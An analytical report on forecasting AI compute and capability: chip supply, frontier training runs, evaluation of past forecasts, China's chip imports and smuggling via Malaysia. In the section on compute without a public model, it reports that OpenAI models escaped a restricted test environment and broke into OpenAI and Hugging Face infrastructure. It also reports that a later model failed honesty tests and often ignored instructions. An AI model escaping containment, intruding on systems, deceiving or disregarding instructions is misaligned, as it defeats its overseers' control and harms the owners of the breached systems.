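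The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows because they use only part of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of running compute at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives an example in which they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales, they reach 80% in about three years.

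For the next few years, slower chip production won't necessarily slow the leading developers, as long as they can outbid other users. Once they use most of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. For it to keep quadrupling after that, spending on AI data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

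Until 2025, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, continued that scaling, with ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4 according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explained in an interview quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* that the company had no single cluster large enough and had to train the model across several.

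GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, 11.4 points above GPT-4. Ten times the compute should add about 9 points, so the model did at least as well as expected for its size. tmychow reaches the same conclusion from Meta's Llama 3 models. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and in August 2025 GPT-5 scored 150, more than 12 points above GPT-4.5. Achieving that gain through compute alone would have required about 21 times as much, yet Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

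OpenAI had reason to focus on post-training because an extra dollar could improve performance more there than in pre-training. Reasoning techniques had cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, though the factor varies among benchmarks. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve what earlier took $200 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

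OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because post-training needs many experiments and carefully prepared problems, and both are slower and more expensive with a large model. Meanwhile Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023.

A lack of chips was probably not the main obstacle to a larger pre-training run for GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to stay on the old trend. At 40% of peak speed, 145,000 H100s could do that in 100 days. OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, although they were spread over several sites and many were being used for experiments or to serve users.

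Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the same period. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than rivals' models. A forecaster who tracked only the largest runs would have greatly overestimated the compute used to train the best models.

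OpenAI's R&D compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is therefore not evidence that compute had stopped mattering. Training compute is also hard to separate from research compute. If a large model generates training material for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the compute used to train the large model should count towards the smaller one's total.

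Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would return to larger runs, because developers would soon use up the easy gains from post-training. The first evidence supports this. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas. If these were Blackwells running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, the run would total about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to train the model that was due a year earlier on the old trend. New chips did lead to a new model here, but a forecaster who assumed a steady relationship between the two would already have been wrong about GPT-5.

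### Chips that are not yet running

Chips do nothing for capability until someone installs them and supplies electricity. Because the stock grows so fast, even a short wait leaves many of them idle. If every chip takes the same time to install:

share running = 1 ÷ g^L

Here g is the factor by which the stock grows in a year, and L is the installation time in years. If the stock triples every year, 76% of chips are running when installation takes one quarter, and 58% when it takes two. Epoch AI estimates that Google was running about 69% of its chips at the end of 2025, or 3.4 million H100e out of 5 million.

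There is little evidence on how long chips sit idle between delivery and use. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had reduced this to "within weeks". If the whole industry cut the delay from three months to one while the stock of chips was tripling annually, the shorter delay alone would raise the compute in operation by 20%. Delays can also grow suddenly. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many Blackwell systems for months after cloud companies had received them.

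An average delay can also be misleading. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit idle for a year and the rest start running at once. If the stock of chips tripled during that year, 56% would be running. A forecaster who assumed that every chip sits idle for a year would estimate 33%.

Electricity could become a more lasting obstacle. The 4.5 million H100 equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2025 would need at least 3.7 GW, almost twice OpenAI's total capacity at the time, even if all of them were Blackwells. Cooling and power conversion add another 10% to 70%. A buyer whose site has neither a grid connection nor its own generators has to store the chips until it has power.

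Chip sales reveal a power shortage only after a delay. Companies may keep buying chips for a while to secure their place in the queue, but as Epoch AI points out, they won't indefinitely buy chips they can't use. Strong sales are therefore good evidence that there was no severe power shortage some months ago, but weaker evidence about today.

If power becomes the main limit, megawatts will be a better guide than chip counts. A developer that replaced its H100s with Blackwells would get 76% more compute from the same electricity, but a count of all chips ever sold would still include the H100s. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power would grow about 2.5 times a year, down from a little over three. Its compute would grow faster than its power because chips keep getting more efficient.

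### Compute without a public model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed its work for reasons unrelated to chip supply. During a test in July, some of its models escaped their restricted environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and delayed GPT-6 Astra, the Bulgarian newspaper Standart reported.

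Two weeks of progress at the current pace is about half an ECI point, far too little to notice when scores are uncertain by around three points in either direction. OpenAI could also use the chips for other work, since the pause covered only one kind of training. A six-month pause would be easier to notice because the frontier normally gains 7 points in that time, though other developers would presumably continue training.

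In late September, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost* adds that the model often ignored instructions. OpenAI instead released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which ranks below GPT-6 Astra. Comparing OpenAI's compute with its public models that autumn would have shown more spending but no improvement in its best public model. An index of released models can't show how large an improvement GPT-6.1 Astra was.

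METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated is higher than the company's own published figure, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to the website Globaia. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion. Despite its unusual access, METR could not establish how much compute went into the gains it measured.

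### Delayed, changed and hidden gains

These cases call for different corrections to a forecast. Installation times, overheating racks, late grid connections and short pauses delay capability gains. If a forecaster ignores a constant delay, the error does not grow. Leaving out a three-month delay, for example, makes the forecast about 3.5 ECI points too high next year and the year after. The delay affects the growth rate only while it is getting longer or shorter.

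New training methods, the split of compute between R&D and inference, and the share of world compute that leading developers can obtain all change the size of capability gains. If a forecaster misses one of these changes, the error grows over time. A forecaster who missed the arrival of reasoning models was off by 8 points after one year and 16 after two, on top of the initial jump. A permanent power shortage also changes the size of gains, because it limits how much compute developers can ever run, not just when they can start.

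When a developer doesn't release a model, its gains don't show up in public scores. Those scores are then only a minimum for what the leading developers can do, and their actual capabilities may be several months ahead. If the developer later fixes the model or carries its improvements into the next one, the public data will show a delay followed by a sudden jump. A forecaster who sees public progress stall while compute keeps growing should check for cancelled releases before concluding that extra compute has stopped helping.

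## How well have forecasts based on compute done so far?

Forecasters have predicted the supply of AI chips fairly well, but they have done worse at predicting who would get the chips and what developers would do with them. The evidence for this is thin because few published forecasts have all three things needed to score them: a number, a deadline that has passed and a measured outcome.

### Two early forecasts

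In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used trends in compute to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do the work people do, would arrive. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train one, using several "biological anchors" such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then asked when a developer could afford that much:

affordable effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

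Her median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compares the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with later data from Epoch AI. Spending and the price of compute came out close to what she expected, even though her forecast predates the data-centre boom. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the later estimate is 3.0. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she forecast. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap.

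An error of that size moves the date by a decade. Effective compute would take 22 years to grow a trillionfold, roughly the increase the review considers, if it multiplied by 3.6 each year, and 12 years if it multiplied by 10.7.

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image-recognition models, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She used a lower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for AGI. The argument was reasonable, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. She had also warned readers: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

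According to Astral Codex Ten, her date is about twenty years too late. That judgment is based on newer forecasts, since there is no agreed arrival date to compare hers with. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model, it gave 2030. The estimates compared earlier have wide ranges, so the algorithmic gain of 3.0 is uncertain, but nearly all of them are well above 1.3.

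Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote *AI and Compute* for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to examine how long the growth in training compute could continue. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. They priced this trend at Google's cloud rates, about $450 for 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. At those rates, GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, would have cost $1.65 million to train. A model that kept to the trend would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only eleven months later.

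The supply of chips set an earlier limit. *AI and Compute* calculates that by the end of 2025, one model on the trend line would need every GPU in every data centre for three years. The calculation assumed that about 35 million accelerators reach data centres each year, far more than the number of AI chips in Epoch AI's data. But compute on the trend line doubles so quickly that even a tenfold error in supply changes the date by only 11 months.

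Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. An earlier forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, had pointed out that staying on the trend would take a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's. No run came close, and GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, less than a quarter of what the trend required for the end of 2021. Since then, the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year.

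The forecast was right, but it was easy to make, because no trend that outgrows a national economy can last. Lohn and Musser's conclusions from it held up less well. They advised policymakers to prioritize researchers over computing power, and thought better algorithms and hardware were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in compute. Growth in compute did slow, but the capabilities of the best models improved faster in 2024 than before.

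### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over most AI research by the end of 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) worked out how many chips this would take and whether they would exist. He labelled his confidence in each part of the forecast (production, distribution and usage), which makes it unusually easy to score.

For production he multiplied two trends. He expected chips to do 1.35 times as much work per area of silicon each year, and the industry to make 1.65 times as much area:

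1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25

The world's stock would therefore grow 2.25 times a year, from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 18 million a year later, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025 is about 20 million, 11% above the projection. (The two counts differ slightly in coverage. Dean leaves out chips as weak as the H20, but these add little to Epoch AI's total.)

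No complete count exists yet for 2026. If sales have kept growing at their recent rate, the total will reach about 53 million in December, a third more than Dean projected.

His total was more accurate than some of the predictions behind it. He expected packaging capacity to double each year and harder manufacturing to offset some of the gain, but TSMC's capacity grew only about 1.7-fold in 2025. He also thought a shortage of logic wafers "very unlikely" within three years, yet by 2026 customers couldn't get enough 3 nm capacity. He was right that packaging and memory would be the main limits in 2025.

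Dean then divided the stock among companies, starting from their announced investment plans and estimating how much would go on AI servers. Google had announced $75 billion for 2025 but spent over $90 billion. Dean's figures give Google about 4 million H100e at the end of that year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 million.

He did better on the leading developer, which he modelled on OpenAI:

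| OpenAI in 2025 | Dean's projection | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average compute in use | 1 million H100e | about 0.9 million H100e |
| Spending on compute | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Growth in compute | 3.4× a year | 3.2× or 4.5× |
| Share of compute serving users | 30% | about 50% |

The first estimate assumes steady growth between Epoch AI's figures for the start and end of the year. Dean gives two figures for spending, in different tables. Epoch AI's growth estimates differ because one is based on power and another on spending.

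The last row covers the usage step, which Dean called "a best guess not an informed forecast". He expected the share of compute used to serve users to fall from 33% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. At OpenAI it rose from roughly a quarter to a half. He also put research experiments at 4% of compute in 2024, but according to Epoch AI they took most of it. Definitions may explain some of this difference, since a large training run that doesn't lead to a product can count as either training or an experiment.

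These errors carry over into the size of training runs. Dean projected that the leading developer would train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, may have used about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Dean's includes all the developer's training compute over those months. But a forecaster who was nearly right about chips would still have expected a model trained with more than twice as much compute, seven months earlier.

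It is not yet known whether the chips will lead to the capabilities that AI 2027 forecasts. AI 2027 expects the first of these, an AI system that writes software better than any person, in the first quarter of 2027.

### A claim about 2030

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chip production could support training runs with 100,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by 2030, while existing growth rates would require only 10,000 times as much. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), made this claim in almost the same words, so its repetition in 2026 is not new evidence.

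Nobody can score the claim yet, but we can calculate how many chips it requires. At 40% of peak speed, one H100e performs about 7 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. In that time, a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would need about 29 million H100e, and one 100,000 times the size would need 290 million. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about 860 million H100e by the end of 2029, and the larger run would use a third of them. If growth drops to 1.5-fold after 2026, the larger run would need every chip in the world.

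Electricity looks like the tighter limit. Dean expects a data centre to need 550 watts per H100e by 2027. At that rate, the smaller run would draw 16 gigawatts and the larger one 160. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects the largest runs of 2030 to need between 4 and 16 gigawatts, and considers runs of about 10 gigawatts feasible. Training for 300 days would cut the larger figure to about 53 gigawatts, and newer chips will cut it further, but 53 gigawatts is still more than three times the top of that range. The factor of 100,000 is therefore best read as an upper limit that accounts for chip supply but not electricity.

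The forecasts of chip output behind such claims cover a wide range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the number of AI chips made each year could grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 annually until 2030, which works out to between 7.4 million and 144 million chips in 2030. Sales measured in compute have grown 2.5-fold a year, partly because each chip is faster, so growth in the number of chips is within the range so far, but the range is so wide that growth was likely to fall within it.

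### Huawei's output

In December 2025, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, compared Huawei's production with Nvidia's. His median case had Huawei making 400,000 AI chips in 2025. To be safe, he added a case with "very aggressive" assumptions and 800,000 chips, double the highest public estimate he knew of. About 800,000 is now the usual estimate. Epoch AI later settled on that figure, and a Chinese count cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives 812,000.

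Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had already published the higher figure when McGuire wrote. Their September report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put Ascend output for 2025 at 805,000. McGuire credits their firm, SemiAnalysis, with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, but that appears to be its forecast for 2026.

His main conclusion still holds, because even a doubled figure for Huawei is small compared with Nvidia's. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei made only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and would make 4% as much in 2026. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 also comes to about 4%.

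Patel and colleagues made a bolder prediction, that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 because it would lack high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Until then, the company had relied on stockpiles. It had obtained 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and China had bought 13 million stacks of HBM abroad. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between when the United States announced controls on HBM and when it began enforcing them. The 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, at about eight stacks per chip.

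They expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. Huawei would then depend on the Chinese manufacturer CXMT, which they thought could make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 Ascends. They forecast 250,000 to 300,000 for the year, compared with 805,000 in 2025.

Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 seems to be far too low, although the year isn't over. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips, at least five times as many. It agrees that memory is the bottleneck, so Patel and colleagues apparently identified the right constraint but underestimated how many chips it would allow. Their figure assumed no smuggling and applied to the 910C. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series uses its own types of memory, according to Tom's Hardware, so a count of standard HBM stacks may no longer show how many chips the company can make.

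### Nvidia's exports to China

The largest forecast errors on China came from a decision in Beijing. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review. The chips also had to pass independent testing in the United States and faced a 25% tariff (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

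Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies export controls, then forecast that China would acquire compute equivalent to 320,000 B300 Blackwell chips in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legal H200 imports to make up about 60% of this compute and Huawei's chips about 25%, with smuggling and illicit production abroad supplying the rest. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the forecast amounts to 800,000 H100e, including 480,000 H200s.

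Very few H200s reached China. In June, AP reported that Nvidia had earned nothing from the chip there. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that in early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each. A press report in July had said Chinese approvals would probably total under 200,000.

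Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia also left them out of its sales forecast. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. Financial Express cautions that the $2.4 billion covers every licensed Hopper product. If it all came from H200s at $25,000 to $35,000 each, Nvidia sold between 69,000 and 96,000 chips.

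If China gets up to 100,000 H200s and Huawei produces the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects, H200s will supply closer to 10% than 60% of China's new compute this year, not counting smuggled chips. Grunewald's total may still be about right, because he expected only about 200,000 H100e from Huawei, and that low estimate would roughly offset the shortfall in H200s. Checking only the total would therefore miss both errors.

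Beijing held the H200s back because it wanted companies to use domestic processors. Supply wasn't short, since the chips in Hong Kong alone exceed the 480,000 McGuire expected, and Washington apparently wasn't the obstacle either. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export-control office had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. McGuire misread Beijing's motive too. He called China's earlier refusal of American chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", but eleven months later most H200s were still waiting to enter.

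ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to CNA. These weaker chips comply with the export rules. Grunewald's forecast had no category for them, so the orders may still change how accurate the forecast turns out to be.

In December 2025, TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take about 50% of the country's high-end market in 2026, but by August it expected nearly 90%, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of this change has to come from foreign chips that TrendForce no longer expects to arrive. If foreign sales had matched the first forecast, a 90% share would have required nine times as many domestic chips as TrendForce first expected, but it now expects domestic shipments to be 83% higher than in 2025.

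Domestic chips could also reach 90% of China's AI chip market while that market shrinks. By the count Tom's Hardware uses, China bought 4 million AI chips in 2025, 1.64 million of them domestic. If domestic sales grew by 83%, they would reach 3 million. If that were 90% of the market, the total would be 3.3 million chips, a sixth fewer than in 2025.

Even Nvidia's starting share of the Chinese market is in dispute. The same count puts it at 55% in 2025, while the brokerage Bernstein, which AP cites, puts it at about 40%. Because these estimates differ by about 15 percentage points, forecasts of market share can't be scored more precisely than that.

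### Where the errors came from

The table sorts the forecasts by what went wrong. Where 2026 is the target year, the right-hand figure is itself an estimate.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome or latest estimate | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | Algorithms |
| Dean, H100e made in 2025 | 11 million | over 10 million | Small |
| Dean, share of compute serving users, 2025 | 30% | about 50% | Use of the chips |
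| McGuire, Huawei chips in 2025 (median case) | 400,000 | about 800,000 | Production |
| Patel and colleagues, Huawei chips in 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 1.5 million | Production |
| Grunewald, H200 share of China's new compute, 2026 | 60% | about 10% | Policy |
| TrendForce, domestic share in China, 2026 | 50% | nearly 90% | Policy |

Forecasts of chip production had much smaller errors where companies publish accounts. Dean could use Nvidia's revenue and TSMC's plans, while forecasts of Huawei's output relied on guesses about stockpiles, yields and smuggling, and were wrong by a factor of two to five.

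A better model of factories would not have improved Grunewald's or TrendForce's forecasts, because their errors were about policy. The chips existed, but one government's decision kept them out of China. Reversing that decision could bring in 600,000 of them within weeks. A forecaster can account for this by giving a figure and a probability for each outcome, instead of one average that matches neither.

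The step from compute to capability has the weakest record, mainly because hardly anyone has made a forecast that outsiders can check. Cotra was wrong about an input to her forecast, and it is too early to judge the date she predicted. The projection by Whitfill and colleagues comes closest to a real test, and models reached a 16-hour horizon about a year earlier than it implied. Both erred on the side of slower progress. Two cases are too few to establish a general bias, especially as the same acceleration in 2024 explains much of the second error.

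Three of the seven forecasts in the table run to the end of 2026, so their final outcomes aren't known yet. Those with known outcomes give less evidence than their number suggests, because the outcome figures come from a handful of organisations that use each other's work. For example, Epoch AI based its Huawei estimate for 2025 largely on SemiAnalysis's work, so the close match between the two can't count as a success for SemiAnalysis.

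## To which country does a chip belong?

A company from one country can own chips in a second and rent them to a customer from a third. A country's chip total therefore depends on the rule used to assign chips to countries. Researchers use four rules, which assign a chip to the country where it is located, where its owner is based, where its user is based, or where the developer of the model trained on it is headquartered.

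### One cluster under four rules

The American cloud company Oracle reportedly runs a cluster of Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, and rents it to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the cluster has a capacity of 100,000 H100e.

| Rule | Country | What enters its total |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | 100,000 H100e |
| Owner | United States | 100,000 H100e |
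| User | China | 100,000 H100e |
| Developer's headquarters | China | The FLOP of any model trained there, if someone has estimated it |

The last rule measures work done rather than capacity. China's total would rise by 7 × 10^26 FLOP if ByteDance trained one model on the whole cluster for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, but it wouldn't change if ByteDance used the same chips to pick videos for TikTok's users.

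The choice of rule matters far more for China than for the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. With a world total of 20 million H100e, that is roughly 14 million for the American companies and 1 million for the Chinese ones. Counting the Johor cluster as ByteDance's instead of Oracle's would lower the American figure by 0.7% and raise the Chinese figure by 10%.

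The best rule depends on the question. Location determines which country supplies the electricity and whose police can enter the building. Ownership determines who can rent the chips to someone else when the contract ends. A forecaster who wants to know how good a country's models will be should count chips by user, because Oracle's chips in Johor improve ByteDance's models, not Oracle's or Malaysia's. However, use is the hardest of the four to observe.

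The same problem affects the rest of the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a position in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's headquarters nor an activity's location proves that a government controls the activity.

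### Counting the clusters people know about

The simplest way to count by location is to list clusters and note where each one is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and colleagues, uses public information to cover 500 clusters built between 2019 and 2025. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15%. But the researchers estimated that the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total as of March 2025.

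A partial list gives the right shares only if it covers every country equally well:

apparent ratio = true ratio × (share of American compute found ÷ share of Chinese compute found)

Suppose the United States has four times as much compute as China, and researchers find 15% of the American compute but 12% of the Chinese compute. Their list will show a ratio of five to one, which is the ratio in this dataset. Nobody knows the actual coverage rates for the two countries or can correct for them.

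The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data to compare countries and warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. The figures are a lower bound on the amount of compute in China, but not necessarily on China's share, because the list also leaves out most American compute.

People tend to drop such warnings when they reuse the figures. In early 2026 the Japanese bank MUFG published a chart in which the United States "controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute" and China has 15%. The chart credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, and the shares match those of Pilz and colleagues, but it doesn't mention coverage, so it presents shares of known clusters as shares of the world's compute. It also uses the word "controls", although the figures are based on where the chips are located, not on who controls them.

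Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* does the same with a different edition of the data. It gives the United States 77.6% of "global" throughput, based on 482 clusters with known locations and speeds out of 786 in the dataset. The 75% and 77.6% figures come from editions of the same incomplete list, so their similarity is not independent confirmation of either.

### Counting with customs records

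Most AI chips leave Taiwan or another Asian manufacturing country before anyone uses them, so customs records can show where they go even when nobody has announced a data centre. In October 2026, Epoch AI released a dataset that combines these records with estimates of the chips countries make for themselves. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips.

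Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives the American share by year from the same data: 60–63% in 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. About half of all compute sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year, so the American share of the stock was then around 67%. By this count, MUFG's figure of 75% was about eight points too high. The newsletter also reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the compute, because its chips are weaker on average.

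Trade statistics also have serious defects, one of which is that customs codes don't separate AI hardware from other electronics. Code 8471 covers data-processing machines, including laptops as well as AI servers. Code 854231 covers processors and controllers, including those in phones and cars. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 854231 as a proxy for AI chips and finds $304 billion of world imports in 2023. Nvidia's entire revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2024 was $61 billion, so most of those imports must have been other chips.

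Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier, Tom's Hardware reported. Laptops can't plausibly explain such a jump, so AI servers probably account for most of it. But the trade codes cover whole machines, so the figure also includes their memory, cooling and ordinary processors. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* nevertheless describes the April figure, $2.74 billion, as GPU imports.

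A press report relayed by TrendForce compared Malaysia's $5.33 billion of imports from February to April 2025 with the $43 billion of revenue that Nvidia expected for the same quarter. The imports equal about an eighth of that revenue, but this isn't Malaysia's share of Nvidia's sales because the imports include other companies' products and server components other than Nvidia's chips.

Chips can also cross more than one border. If a manufacturer packages a chip in Taiwan and another company builds it into a server in Mexico for export to the United States, the chip enters both Mexican and American import figures, so adding up every country's imports would count it twice. Mexico supplies about a quarter of American imports of AI-related goods, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*. Hong Kong has the largest imports under code 854231 because traders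 there re-export most of the goods.

Chip statistics can miss chips shipped inside other products. South Korea is home to two of the three large HBM makers, yet it imports more semiconductors from the United States than it exports there, as the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) points out. One reason is that much Korean memory goes to Taiwan for packaging and reaches American data centres inside servers from a third country.

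Nvidia reports revenue by the country where it sends the bill, so its accounts don't reliably show where its chips go. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, it billed customers in Singapore for 18% of its revenue but shipped less than 2% there. Multinational companies often handle their invoices in Singapore and have the goods delivered elsewhere. A forecaster who used the billing figures to estimate deliveries would have credited Singapore with at least nine times as many chips as it received.

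### The gap in Malaysia's records

When goods move from one country to another, both customs services should record the trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, used this to look for hidden shipments in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports:

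unexplained imports = $3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

The suspected explanation is that smugglers declared the servers as other goods when exporting them from Malaysia. Chinese importers had less reason to lie, since American export rules don't bind China's customs service. The servers would then appear correctly in Chinese records but be missing from Malaysian ones.

Server prices from an American indictment allow a rough estimate of how many chips $3.2 billion would buy. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes the case, in which 27 servers worth about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, allegedly reached a Chinese buyer through Kuala Lumpur. At that price, $3.2 billion buys about 11,400 servers, or roughly 91,000 chips if each server has eight, a common design.

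Malaysian customs officers have caught people mislabeling AI servers, as this explanation requires. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 officers found 30 servers with AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport, with paperwork that described them as electric components on their way to another Asian country. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* adds that officials link the same group to at least five cases, worth over $25 million in total. The seizures show that the method exists, but they amount to less than 1% of the gap and took place after the period that Juniewicz studied.

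The motive was also weaker for most of that period, because Malaysia did not require permits for exports of American AI chips until the middle of 2025. In June 2025, its trade ministry still said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Fortune (2025). Before the permit requirement, an exporter had nothing to hide from Malaysian customs, though it might still have wanted to hide the shipment from Nvidia or American investigators.

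Several lawful practices could produce a gap of the same kind:

- Customs services usually record imports by country of origin. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a dealer in Singapore who ships them to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia.
- Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not count as Malaysian exports at all.
- Exporters and importers can file the same machine under different codes, for example as a server and as parts.
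- Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't. This adds a few per cent and can't explain a sixfold difference.

The first of these deserves the most attention because Malaysia has a large server industry. TrendForce cites a report that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in Johor in 2023, and that the American company Super Micro began shipping from a new plant there at the end of 2024, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month. Many of their products are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

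Prices per machine would help separate the two explanations, since ordinary servers cost a small fraction of $281,000. Without those prices, the gap is good evidence that a lot of trade went unrecorded on the Malaysian side, but weaker evidence that the goods were AI chips. The title claims only that the data are consistent with smuggling, and the data support little more than that. The gap also doesn't capture chips that smugglers misdescribed to both customs services.

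### Who owns the chips?

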